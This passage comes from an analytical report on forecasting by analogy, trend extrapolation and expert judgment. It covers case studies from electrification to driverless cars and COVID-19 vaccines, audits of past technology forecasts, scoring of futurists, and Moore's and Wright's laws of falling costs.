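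The best rules also selected companies that were similar in at least one respect, rather than in all respects. Theising takes this as support for the outside view. A looser rule also brings in a wider variety of companies, which may improve calibration by making the forecast less specific.

The results probably overstate how well a forecaster would have done at the time. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Theising compared 67,420 combinations of measures and settings for each forecast length, and then picked the best ones using results from the whole period. A forecaster in 1990 would not have known which combination would do best. Theising also leaves open whether the differences between methods are statistically significant.

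A well-calibrated forecast can still be imprecise. When the reference class was all companies, the one-year forecasts differed from perfect calibration by only half a percentage point on average, even though they ignored everything that distinguishes one company from another. For 3M, a large and long-established manufacturer, the best algorithm gave about an 8% chance that sales would shrink by at least a quarter in the year after 2018, and an 11% chance that they would grow by more than 45%. Analysts' forecasts of sales growth ranged only from −2.4% to 3.3%. Theising warns that such a narrow range could make people overconfident, but 3M may also have been much steadier than the companies in its class.

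For Amazon, an exceptional case, the reference class was a reasonable guide to sales growth once the company was established, but a poor guide to its early growth. Amazon's sales grew by 2,891% in the year after 1995 and by 823% in the year after that, far beyond most of the class. Later, its growth usually fell between the middle of the class and the top tenth.

The results also leave out companies that disappeared, because the test needs a sales figure at the end of each forecast. After one year, 97% of companies were still in the data, but after ten years only 48% were. The ten-year forecasts therefore describe how fast a company will grow if it survives, but not how likely it is to survive, which matters a lot to an investor.

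An algorithm makes it harder for forecasters to pick a convenient class and lets others check the choice. But it needs a lot of data and assumes that the same measures will keep predicting growth in the same way. For 3M, it chose 1,074 records from 109,792 candidates. Goodwin and colleagues had only 23 older products, and with so few, their rule for finding the most similar one did little better than chance.

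## Analogy forecasts that can now be checked

Records of past sales and construction costs let researchers test analogies on dozens of cases, but few involve a technology that changed a whole society. For such technologies, the evidence is mostly individual forecasts published before the outcome was clear. Schnaars (2009), in *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, traced two of the longest-running examples from the twentieth century and concluded that both analogies did more to misdirect people than to help them gauge future demand.

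Two cases are too few to show how often analogies mislead. Analogies that people have repeated for decades are also especially likely to have failed so far, because people stop forecasting that a technology will follow its predecessor's course once it has.

The best-known forecasts about computers, the internet, driverless cars and vaccines are a biased sample too, because people mostly remember forecasts that were very right or very wrong. Hand-picked cases reveal ways of failing but give no failure rate. The errors in these cases are mainly of three kinds:

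- *Wrong case.* The older technology differed in a way that mattered, so its course was a poor guide.
- *Wrong speed.* The new technology took a similar course but moved faster or slower, or started later.
- *Missing cause.* Something that sped up or held back the new technology had no counterpart in the older one.

### Computers and electric motors

By the late 1980s, American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts how the economist Paul David tried to explain this in a 1990 article by comparing the spread of computers with that of electricity. People now apply the same precedent to AI.

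David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that for about three decades before the First World War ended, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference was more than 5% a year.

Their explanation starts with the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, heavy shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, with each motor driving a group of machines. The gains were larger when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

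Owners were slow to do this because their old factories still worked, and cheap electricity from central power stations became widely available only after about 1914. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

David suggested that computers were at a similarly early stage. In 1979, computing equipment supplied between 0.6% and 1.5% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment, depending on the definition. By 1990 it supplied 13.8%. David and Wright judged that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerized as manufacturing had been electrified at the start of the century.

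That amounts to an anchor year of about 1900. The electrical surge began in 1919, so a literal reading would put the computer surge at around 2007. The actual surge began around 1995. Output per hour in private business grew by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and by about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998. The faster growth ended in about 2005, just before the literal forecast would have had it begin. The forecast would also have made the surge too long, since David and Wright say that the high growth that began in the 1920s continued into the 1970s.

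They did not make this forecast and warned others against making it. They thought history showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but said this was "not the same thing as predicting" that a surge must follow. They also warned that matching statistics can be coincidences. Although small motors spread between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the same rate as computers later did, the implied date was off by more than a decade.

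David's analogy was therefore a good reason to expect that slow growth might not last, but a poor guide to timing. Someone in 1990 who extended the slow growth of the previous 15 years would have missed the surge but been roughly right about the 15 years after it. David and Wright also saw signs of faster growth ahead, but they were writing in 1999, when the surge had already begun about four years earlier.

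Critics dispute whether electricity caused the earlier surge. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) quotes economist Richard Langlois, who notes that productivity rose across many sectors in the 1920s. He thinks America's willingness to let new businesses displace old ones might explain this better than any particular technology does. David and Wright drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggested to them a common cause such as electrification.

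A new source of power and a more competitive economy would both affect many industries at once, so the breadth of the surge doesn't favor either explanation. Britain is a better test. Its factories were about as electrified as America's by the end of the 1930s, and their productivity also grew faster than before the First World War. But it grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s.

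So electrification probably helped, but it doesn't explain by itself why the American surge was so large. David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration, which helped push hourly wages 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and reorganizing work. Anyone who uses the American productivity figures to forecast the effects of computers is therefore also assuming that comparable changes will accompany them.

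### The internet and the fax machine

The economist Paul Krugman took a much dimmer view of computers. Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, forecast that productivity would drop sharply that year. He also predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. (Some accounts place this line in a piece he wrote for the New York Times Magazine in 1996, but Snopes confirms that it comes from the 1998 column, which appeared in the technology magazine Red Herring.)

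The fax comparison was based on an argument about networks. Ten users can form 45 pairs and 20 users can form 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections. Enthusiasts concluded that a network becomes much more valuable as it grows. Krugman replied that most of those connections are worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and he expected the internet's growth to slow drastically once this became apparent.

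The internet instead reached about a billion users by 2005. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* calls this half of the forecast completely wrong, because people turned out to have a lot to say to each other. They also used the internet to shop, search and watch videos, which don't require having something to say to a stranger. The fax machine was the wrong analogy because it only sends pages, while the internet could carry many kinds of service.

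The half about the economy is harder to judge, because Krugman didn't say how large the fax machine's effect had been or how to measure the internet's. The productivity surge continued for years after he wrote, which counts against him. But much of it came from making and using computers of all kinds, and productivity growth slowed again while internet use was still spreading. BloombergQuint treats this half as the more interesting one and partly defends it.

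Krugman's other forecasts in the column are easier to check, and two of them also relied on past years. He thought the good productivity figures for 1997 would prove to be a blip, "just like 1992". This anchor-year claim failed. Econlib (2010) notes that productivity growth didn't fall and that inflation didn't go above 4%, though Krugman had thought it easily could. Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he had been wrong to be skeptical about a productivity boom.

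His other comparison was with the 1970s. He predicted another shortage of raw materials within 20 years, with a disruption of oil supplies, a sharp rise in food prices, or both. Prices rose steeply in the 2000s, and Econlib counts this as the one forecast in the column that came true. It was the easiest to get right, since it allowed for either of two events at any time in two decades.

Krugman supported his pessimism with something like an outside view. In 1967, the futurist Herman Kahn had listed 100 innovations he considered very likely. Krugman went through the list, found that only about a third had arrived, and concluded that technology tends to disappoint. But he also noticed that most of the successes involved information processing. If he had used only the predictions about information technology as his reference class, the same list would have given him reason to be more optimistic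 about the internet.

In this dispute, David's loose analogy did better than the forecast of Krugman, a prominent expert. But this is only one comparison, and Krugman's errors were easy to find because he made specific predictions, which David avoided.

### Cryptocurrency and the early internet

The fax quotation resurfaced after Krugman expressed doubts about Bitcoin. According to Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet*, people circulated it to discredit him, reasoning that someone who was wrong about the internet must be wrong about Bitcoin too. That reasoning holds only if Bitcoin resembles the internet, which is the point in dispute.

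Andreessen compared Bitcoin in January 2014 to the internet in 1993. If Bitcoin had grown at the same pace, it would have a billion users in 2026, as the internet did in 2005. Far fewer people than that own any bitcoin, and even fewer use it to pay for things. Its price did rise more than a hundredfold between early 2014 and its 2025 peak, so the comparison was more useful to investors than to anyone predicting how many people would use Bitcoin.

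The forecast that web3 could have a billion users by 2031 cannot be fully checked yet, but it implies a growth rate. In 2022, a16z crypto estimated that web3 had 7 million to 50 million active users. If that was right, reaching a billion by 2031 requires steady growth of 40% to 74% a year, which would put the number of users between about 64 million and 190 million by the middle of 2026. That range is wide because the starting estimate was so uncertain, so it is hard to tell early whether the forecast is wrong.

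Cloud Wars extended a growth rate measured during a boom to make a rival forecast that Ethereum would have a billion users by about 2026. That forecast is already due, and Ethereum has far fewer users, so in this case a trend extrapolation failed before the analogy could be tested.

If the a16z crypto forecast also fails, the missed date alone won't show why. An enthusiast can say that web3 is following the internet more slowly, and a skeptic can say that a financial asset was never likely to spread the way a communication network did.

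### From horses to driverless cars

The entrepreneur Tony Seba opened a 2014 lecture in Auckland with two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York. The first, from 1900, shows a single car on a street full of horse-drawn carriages, and the second, from 1913, shows a single horse on a street full of cars. Metro's *Prepare to be Disrupted* (2014) reports that he then predicted an end to private cars in cities within 15 years and said that gasoline carmakers would be unable to compete by 2025.

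Three years later his think tank, RethinkX, published a detailed forecast, *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017), which predicted that people would give up their own cars and travel in driverless electric taxis owned by fleets. Arbib and Seba opened an article introducing their ideas with the same pair of photographs, as *Report Predicts the End of Individual Car Ownership* (rbregoff, 2017) shows.

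| Forecast | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides cost about 16 cents a mile | 2021 | No company offered this in 2021 |
| Driverless fleets provide 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | About 0.01% in late 2026 |
| Vehicles on US roads fall from 247 million to 44 million | 2030 | More vehicles than in 2017 |
| World oil demand peaks at 100 million barrels a day, then falls to 70 million | 2020 and 2030 | Above 100 million in 2025 |

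The 0.01% figure is a rough estimate based on one company. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, from November 2026, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. Even if every ride covered ten miles with two passengers, that would be about 520 million passenger miles a year, out of the 4 trillion that Arbib and Seba give for 2015. To reach their forecast for 2030, that 520 million would have to grow slightly more than tenfold every year for four years.

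Arbib and Seba called the change inevitable and gave 2030 as the date for most of their figures. A defender could reply that the ten-year period starts only with widespread regulatory approval, which Arbib and Seba expected in 2021 and which has come only in some places. But the forecast would then have no fixed date, because the period could start whenever regulators gave approval.

Arbib and Seba used the horse analogy mainly to persuade, and got their numbers from a cost model. They assumed that a shared taxi would be in use 40% of the time, compared with 4% for a private car, and would last 500,000 miles. They calculated that riding in one would cost a quarter as much per mile as buying and driving a new gasoline car. They then assumed that people would switch along an S-curve, slowly at first and then very quickly, as they had with digital cameras and mobile phones.

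This last step relied most on history. Arbib and Seba write that they know of no market where a tenfold difference in cost failed to cause a disruption. They don't list the markets they considered, and the examples they give are products that succeeded. A proper reference class would also include cheap new products that people expected to spread but that arrived late or never worked well enough.

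The photographs also make the older change look faster than it was. Seba describes the 1900 scene correctly, and the original caption of the National Archives' *Fifth Avenue in New York City on Easter Sunday Morning* points out the lone car. But Fifth Avenue was one of the richest streets in the country. In 1913 the United States had about 1.2 million registered cars, roughly one for every 80 people, and most of the switch from horses was still to come. Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities from Horses?* also disputes the usual account of how cars replaced horses, and argues that social changes did as much as technology to clean up the streets.

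A larger problem is that people could already buy and drive cars like the one in the 1900 photograph. In 2017 nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere without help, so the comparison left out the time needed to finish the invention. The error seems to be in the starting point. If driverless taxis eventually take over, the switch from horses to cars may turn out to have been a reasonable precedent, applied at least a decade too early.

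Other forecasts from the time have done better, some only slightly. The Boston Consulting Group expected shared driverless electric cars to provide 25% of US miles by 2030, according to NBC News' *Why 95 Percent of Your Driving Won't Be in Your Own Car*. That is also far above the current level. The most accurate forecast so far is the one Arbib and Seba attributed to mainstream analysts and set out to refute, that most people would keep their own cars and the change would take several decades. Arbib and Seba also said their forecast of oil demand in 2030 was 40 million barrels a day below the US Energy Information Administration's, which implies that the agency expected about 110 million. Demand has stayed much closer to the agency's forecast than to theirs.

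Seba did better when he forecast costs. Arbib and Seba note that his 2014 book predicted that electric cars with a 200-mile range would sell for $35,000 to $40,000 before subsidies by 2018, and General Motors was selling one by then. He based that forecast on the measured decline in battery costs. Driverless taxis had no cost or usage record of their own to extend.

### The four-year vaccine

Forecasters who used precedents for COVID-19 vaccines made the opposite mistake and expected slower progress than actually occurred. In April 2020, the New York Times reporter Donald McNeil said in a podcast that the record for producing a vaccine was four years, for mumps (recounted in Radiolab, 2020). Thompson (2020), in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, gave the same record and warned that a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive any time soon.

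Other precedents were even less encouraging. Discover's *The Time of Trials* lists development times of 26 years for the human papillomavirus vaccine and 25 for the rotavirus vaccine. The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There’s a Vaccine?* (2020) describes the optimism about an HIV vaccine in 1984 and notes that there was still no vaccine 36 years later.

The table counts the past cases from the end of 2019, when China reported the outbreak, and compares them with forecasts that Thompson collected.

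| Basis of the forecast | When a vaccine would arrive |
|---|---|
| HIV | After 2055 |
| Human papillomavirus | 2045 |
| Rotavirus | 2044 |
| Mumps | End of 2023 |
| Robert van Exan, a vaccine industry veteran | 2021 or 2022 at the earliest |
| Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading expert | During 2021, at the earliest |
| Moderna, for front-line workers | Late 2020 |
| Oxford researchers, for emergency use | September 2020 |

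Nautilus' *Scabs and Failure* (2021) reports that a 90-year-old woman in Coventry, England, received the first dose of an approved COVID-19 vaccine on December 8, 2020. That was 11 months after China reported the outbreak. Regulators had given the vaccine only temporary authorization, a lower bar than the full license the mumps vaccine received. But the US Food and Drug Administration granted a full license in August 2021, still in less than half the time the mumps vaccine took.

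The mumps vaccine was the most favorable precedent, and forecasts based on it were still far too pessimistic. A complete reference class would have done no better, because every other vaccine in it had taken longer. Using Kahneman and Tversky's correction to pull an expert's estimate toward the average for past vaccines would have made the forecast worse. Yudkowsky had this kind of failure in mind when he warned about relying on past cases that differ too much from the one being forecast.

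History of Vaccines' *A COVID-19 Vaccine in Record Time Is Going to Require a Lot* points out that the mumps vaccine holds the record only if the years are counted from when researchers isolated the strain they used. Other scientists had isolated the mumps virus in 1945 and had an earlier vaccine by 1948. If the years are counted from when doctors first identified the disease, Ebola holds the record, at about 40 years.

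The same choice affects the COVID-19 figure. Researchers had already studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and Thompson notes that the SARS virus is about 80% identical to the new one. Counting from the SARS outbreak of 2003 gives about 17 years, which is not unusual for a vaccine. The 11-month figure is the time it took to finish a vaccine when much of the research already existed.

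The main error was overlooking causes that were missing or much weaker in the precedents. Thompson described most of these causes at the time. Companies could overlap the stages of testing instead of waiting months between them. The Gates Foundation planned to pay for factories for seven vaccines before anyone knew which would work. A new kind of vaccine, based on messenger RNA, was much faster to manufacture because it gave the body instructions to make the viral protein.

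None of this made rapid success certain, and even people who knew exactly what had changed couldn't tell how much it would matter. No messenger RNA vaccine for humans had ever come into use, and Thompson quotes Fred Ledley, a scientist at Bentley University, as saying that his data pointed to a lower chance of approval and longer trials. Barney Graham, a government scientist whose group helped design Moderna's vaccine, told Discover that he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years.

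Thompson also notes that fewer than 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. That rate is a poor guide to the prospects of the whole vaccine effort, because researchers were already exploring 95 vaccines and the world needed only one or two to work. If 30 reached trials and each had an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 4%. The true risk was higher because the candidates were not independent, since most aimed at the same part of the virus.

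Experts clearly did better than the precedents in this case. Fauci's estimate was somewhat too long, but far closer than the four-year mumps precedent. The early end of Van Exan's range was off by less than a month, although he had called even 2021 or 2022 very optimistic and unlikely.

The most accurate forecast came from Moderna, which had money at stake. It said it could have a vaccine ready for front-line workers by the end of the year, and US regulators authorized one in December. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher, had told Thompson that biotechnology companies were writing such announcements for their shareholders, and he may have been right about their motives. Moderna's success is weak evidence that companies forecast reliably, because dozens were racing to produce a vaccine and at least one was likely to name a date close to the real one. Sanofi, a much larger company, said to expect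 its vaccine by late 2021, but European regulators didn't approve it until November 2022.

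## Audits of large collections of technology forecasts

Researchers use *audits* to measure how often forecasts fail, which famous cases can't show. They go through a set of old documents, collect every forecast they can check, and score them all by the same rules. The Tauri Group, a US consulting firm that later became Bryce Space and Technology, ran three such audits, starting in 2011 with work for the Department of Defense.

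### How an audit works

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) describes the third audit. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, picked 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It chose them partly for their analytical rigor, so their forecasts are probably better than typical ones. One document contained no original forecasts. The analysts found 769 forecasts in the other 16, judged 761 of them specific enough to check, and were able to check 435 against what happened. They set the rest aside for lack of time or evidence. These omissions favor forecasts about things that someone counts every year, and 135 of the 435 were about population. Only 128 were about technology.

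The analysts then turned the wording into claims they could check. They defined "several" as four to ten, "substantial" growth as more than 30%, and "likely" as "will happen". They dropped forecasts that an event "may" or "could" happen. Fixed definitions make it harder to reinterpret a vague forecast to fit the outcome, but they also change what the forecasters said. For example, someone who thought an event had a 65% chance gets the same score as someone who was certain.

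The analysts counted a forecast as a hit if the error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. An event that came too early was a miss. In 1964, for example, experts forecast that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The closest match the analysts found was the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and they suspected that they had misread the forecast.

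The audit counts easy and difficult forecasts equally. A 1976 NASA report forecast that the US space program would send back more data from space in the years up to 2000 than it had in 1974, and the audit counts this as a hit. The report also forecast that satellites would be sending back at least 10 trillion bits of images a day by 2000, but none had done so by 2017. The audit's database contains that forecast twice, in slightly different words, so it counts as two misses.

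### Trends against experts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the results of the first audit, which covered about 300 forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the hit rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, under the same 30% rule.

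Mullins extended the audit in 2012. According to New Space Economy, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods were significantly better than a random guess.

The table gives the results of the 2018 audit, which left out 12 forecasts with extreme errors. The table omits two methods that had only seven or eight forecasts each.

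| Method | Forecasts | Event happened, at any date | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Experts | 58 | 33% | 17% |

Quantitative trends did significantly better than experts and scenarios, but not significantly better than models or qualitative trends. The comparison is weaker than it looks because each method's forecasts came from only a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND Corporation's 1964 Delphi study. About half of the quantitative trend forecasts weren't about technology, because they came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population.

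The high score for quantitative trends also depends heavily on one NASA document about space technology, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were hits. Without it, the hit rate falls to 38%, the same as for models. The 1964 experts had an especially hard task because about a quarter of their forecasts looked more than 35 years ahead. All of those failed, and leaving them out would raise the experts' hit rate to about 22%, still the lowest in the table.

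Mullins concludes that every method is more accurate than random guessing, which would score a hit about 21% of the time. But the statistical test checked only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, and the experts' hit rate of 17% gives no reason to think that they did better. However, the 21% figure is based on the assumption that the event eventually happens. Only a little over half of the events did, so random guessing would probably score lower in practice.

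The 30% rule also makes long-range forecasts more likely to count as hits, because it allows a window of seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a 30-year one. Mullins calculated that a random date would be a hit 12% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. In the 2018 audit, the hit rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and about 36% for those longer than 20 years, but a rate of about 35% is much further above chance at ten years than at 30.

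The audits differ on how well experts predict whether something will happen. Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the highest number of forecasts whose events happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the 2018 audit, experts had the lowest share of forecast events that happened. That result may reflect the unusual RAND study more than experts in general, but it casts doubt on Fye and colleagues' conclusion.

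### Analogy had no category of its own

Analogy is not one of the seven methods in the 2018 audit, nor does it appear in the abstract of Fye and colleagues' paper. A forecast based on a past case could have been classified under experts, qualitative trends or scenarios, depending on how the document described its method. Hit rates for these three categories range from 17% to 42%, so even knowing that analogy is a qualitative method wouldn't tell us much about its accuracy.

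Many analogies would also have failed the entry requirements. "This is the internet in 1995" gives neither a target date nor anything to measure. The forecast that web3 could reach a billion users by 2031 has both, but the analysts would have dropped it because of the word "could".

To find out how well analogies predict technology, someone would have to go back to the original documents and record which forecasts relied on a past case. The result would still cover only analogies used to make predictions with specific dates, and these may be more careful than the rest.

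### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti studied predictions, published between 1991 and 2000, about ground warfare in about 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. When a writer said that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain statement that it would be available, so they would have kept the web3 forecast.

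Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scientists scoring each one. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving more weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. By looser measures, 81% of the statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. The last measure is a very weak test of a forecast, because researchers can make progress for decades without producing what the forecaster described.

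The average of 0.76 is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the scoring rules account for at least part of the gap. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any developed country had successfully tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. It didn't have to be in wide use, and it didn't matter how early it had arrived. Here is how the two sets of rules would treat a forecast made in 1995 that a weapon will be ready in 2020:

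| What happened | Mullins | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon was ready in 2005 | Miss | Hit |
| It was ready in 2026 | Hit | Miss |
| It did half of what the forecaster described | Miss | Half a hit |
| The forecaster wrote that it "may" be ready | Dropped | Scored as "will" |

The list of statements also includes contradictory forecasts, about half of which had to be right whatever happened. One writer expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another said laser weapons would not be available. They also disagreed about electromagnetic guns.

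The scientists all worked for the Army and made their judgments before 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They took the result as support for using long-range forecasts to plan research. They had good reason to hope for a high score, but they describe their rules openly enough for others to rescore the list.

They also point out that all these audits scored the technologies forecasters named but did not count the important ones that nobody foresaw. A forecaster could therefore get a perfect score by naming three technologies that were easy to predict, even if the forecast missed everything that changed warfare.

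### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1998, Krugman checked a 1967 list of innovations from *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the list more formally, using a panel of judges.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports ratings by eight experts, who scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what the forecasters were thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

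Averaging can produce odd results on this scale. If four judges give a forecast a 1 and four give it a 3, it counts as accurate, even though half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. A forecast that gets a 2 from six judges and a 4 from two fails, even though three-quarters of the panel thinks it came true. The scale also mixes two questions, whether the prediction came true and how impressive it was.

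The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to home receivers and business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Muehlhauser sees no good way to tell whether 45% is a strong result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. But he thinks Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, whose odds imply chances between about 17% and 83%. If they thought the items on the main list were more likely than that, they must have given each one a chance above 83%.

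Kahn and Wiener called the book a framework for speculation and denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser argues that they still presented the list as things that would probably happen. Even if they meant only that each innovation had a good chance of happening, say 65% to 90%, they were overconfident.

### Why computing forecasts did better

Overall, 45% of the forecasts were correct, but accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in each of the other fields.

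Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. By 1967, the technologies behind computers and communication had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Falling costs let more people experiment, which produced further improvements and kept the trends going. Albright therefore advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similarly sustained trends.

Other audits found a similar pattern. Kott and Perconti report an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, compared with 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armor and vehicles. In the first Tauri audit, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though Fye and colleagues couldn't explain the difference from their data. These audits used different rules and mostly different forecasts, so the pattern is probably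 real.

Albright's explanation is plausible, but there is another. Kahn and Wiener nearly always predicted that something *would* become possible. If they were equally optimistic about every field, their forecasts would come true most often in whichever field advanced fastest, even if they had no special insight into it. Computing advanced extremely fast after 1967. An auditor could separate the two explanations only with forecasts that could also fail by being too cautious, such as forecasts of a computer's speed or price in a given year.

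The wording may also have helped. "Pervasive business use of computers" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, while a forecast that people will hibernate for months is easy to judge right or wrong.

If Albright is right, the success of forecasts about computers and the internet depended on steady improvement in cost and performance, so forecasters who compare a new technology to these technologies should check whether it shows the same trend.

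### Scoring the futurists

Reviewers disagree most about scoring when they judge individual people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to answer skeptics who dismiss long-range forecasts, including forecasts about AI, on the grounds that past futurists did badly. He reports on three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he picked because they were famous for their stories, not for being right about the future.

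Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and scored those with a horizon of at least 30 years. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases out of the hit rate. The last column gives the hit rate with those cases counted as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate with ambiguous cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
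| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Whether ambiguous cases are counted makes more difference in small groups of predictions. For Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, the hit rate is 73% without the ambiguous cases and 48% with them. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the writers predicted timing.

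Karnofsky considers Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, based partly on how hard their predictions were. In 1964, for example, Asimov forecast that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. Arb rated difficulty on a five-point scale, but it already knew the outcomes, and a prediction that came true can look more insightful in hindsight. The Clarke predictions that Arb rated difficult came true slightly more often than his others. With a good measure of difficulty, they should have come true less often, but there were only 24 of them, so this could be chance.

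A much harsher review looked at well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that none had a good record. It rated the physicist Michio Kaku 3% accurate and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%. Working from essentially the same list of predictions, Kurzweil's supporters claim that 86% were right. They count those that missed by a year or two as "essentially correct", but there are only 12 of these among the 147 predictions, so most of the disagreement must come from how each side interpreted the predictions and what happened.

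Karnofsky summarizes two other reviews of Kurzweil's predictions, with results that fall in between. About as many of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true.

Reviewers can also agree on a score and disagree about what it means. Karnofsky accepts that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true. Muehlhauser finds this damning because Kahn and Wiener seemed to expect at least 90%. Karnofsky judges forecasters' confidence separately from whether they had anything useful to say, and thinks being right about half the time on interesting questions is respectable. His standard makes sense for deciding whether to read such forecasts at all, but anyone who plans to rely on the stated odds needs Muehlhauser's.

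The harsher review also tried to explain why some forecasters did better than others. It concluded that the worst applied a few big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details, and didn't examine their past mistakes, while the best knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors. This explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't really test it, because the reviewer chose the good forecasters from memory, already knowing that they had done well. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, which takes judgment but not necessarily insight into what will happen.

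Kurzweil is famous for extending trends, but he often assumed that they would speed up, so his failures don't contradict the success of quantitative trends in the Tauri audits. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

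## Trend extrapolation and expert elicitation on technology costs

Numerical trends had the best hit rate in the Tauri Group's 2018 audit, but a hit rate doesn't show how large the errors were. Researchers can measure the size of errors using cost records. Companies and governments have tracked the yearly cost of dozens of technologies, some for decades, which provides enough data for thousands of hindcasts. For a few energy technologies, researchers can also compare trend forecasts with expert predictions.

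### Two rules for falling costs

*Moore's law* began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years. Forecasters now also use the name for trend extrapolation that assumes a technology's cost will keep falling by about the same percentage every year. If a home battery costs $10,000 and its cost falls by 10% a year, it will cost $9,000 after one year, $8,100 after two and about $4,800 after seven.

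*Wright's law*, which comes from a 1936 study of airplane production, links cost to cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, instead of time. Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage, called the *learning rate*. If the learning rate is 20% and a home battery costs $10,000 when manufacturers have made 1 million, it will cost $8,000 when they have made 2 million, $6,400 at 4 million and $5,120 at 8 million, however long that takes.

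Moore's law and Wright's law agree as long as output grows steadily. If cumulative output doubles every 2.1 years, a learning rate of 20% means costs fall 10% a year. If sales slow and the next doubling takes four years, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 10% a year, while Wright's law predicts only about 5%.

### How far a trend can miss

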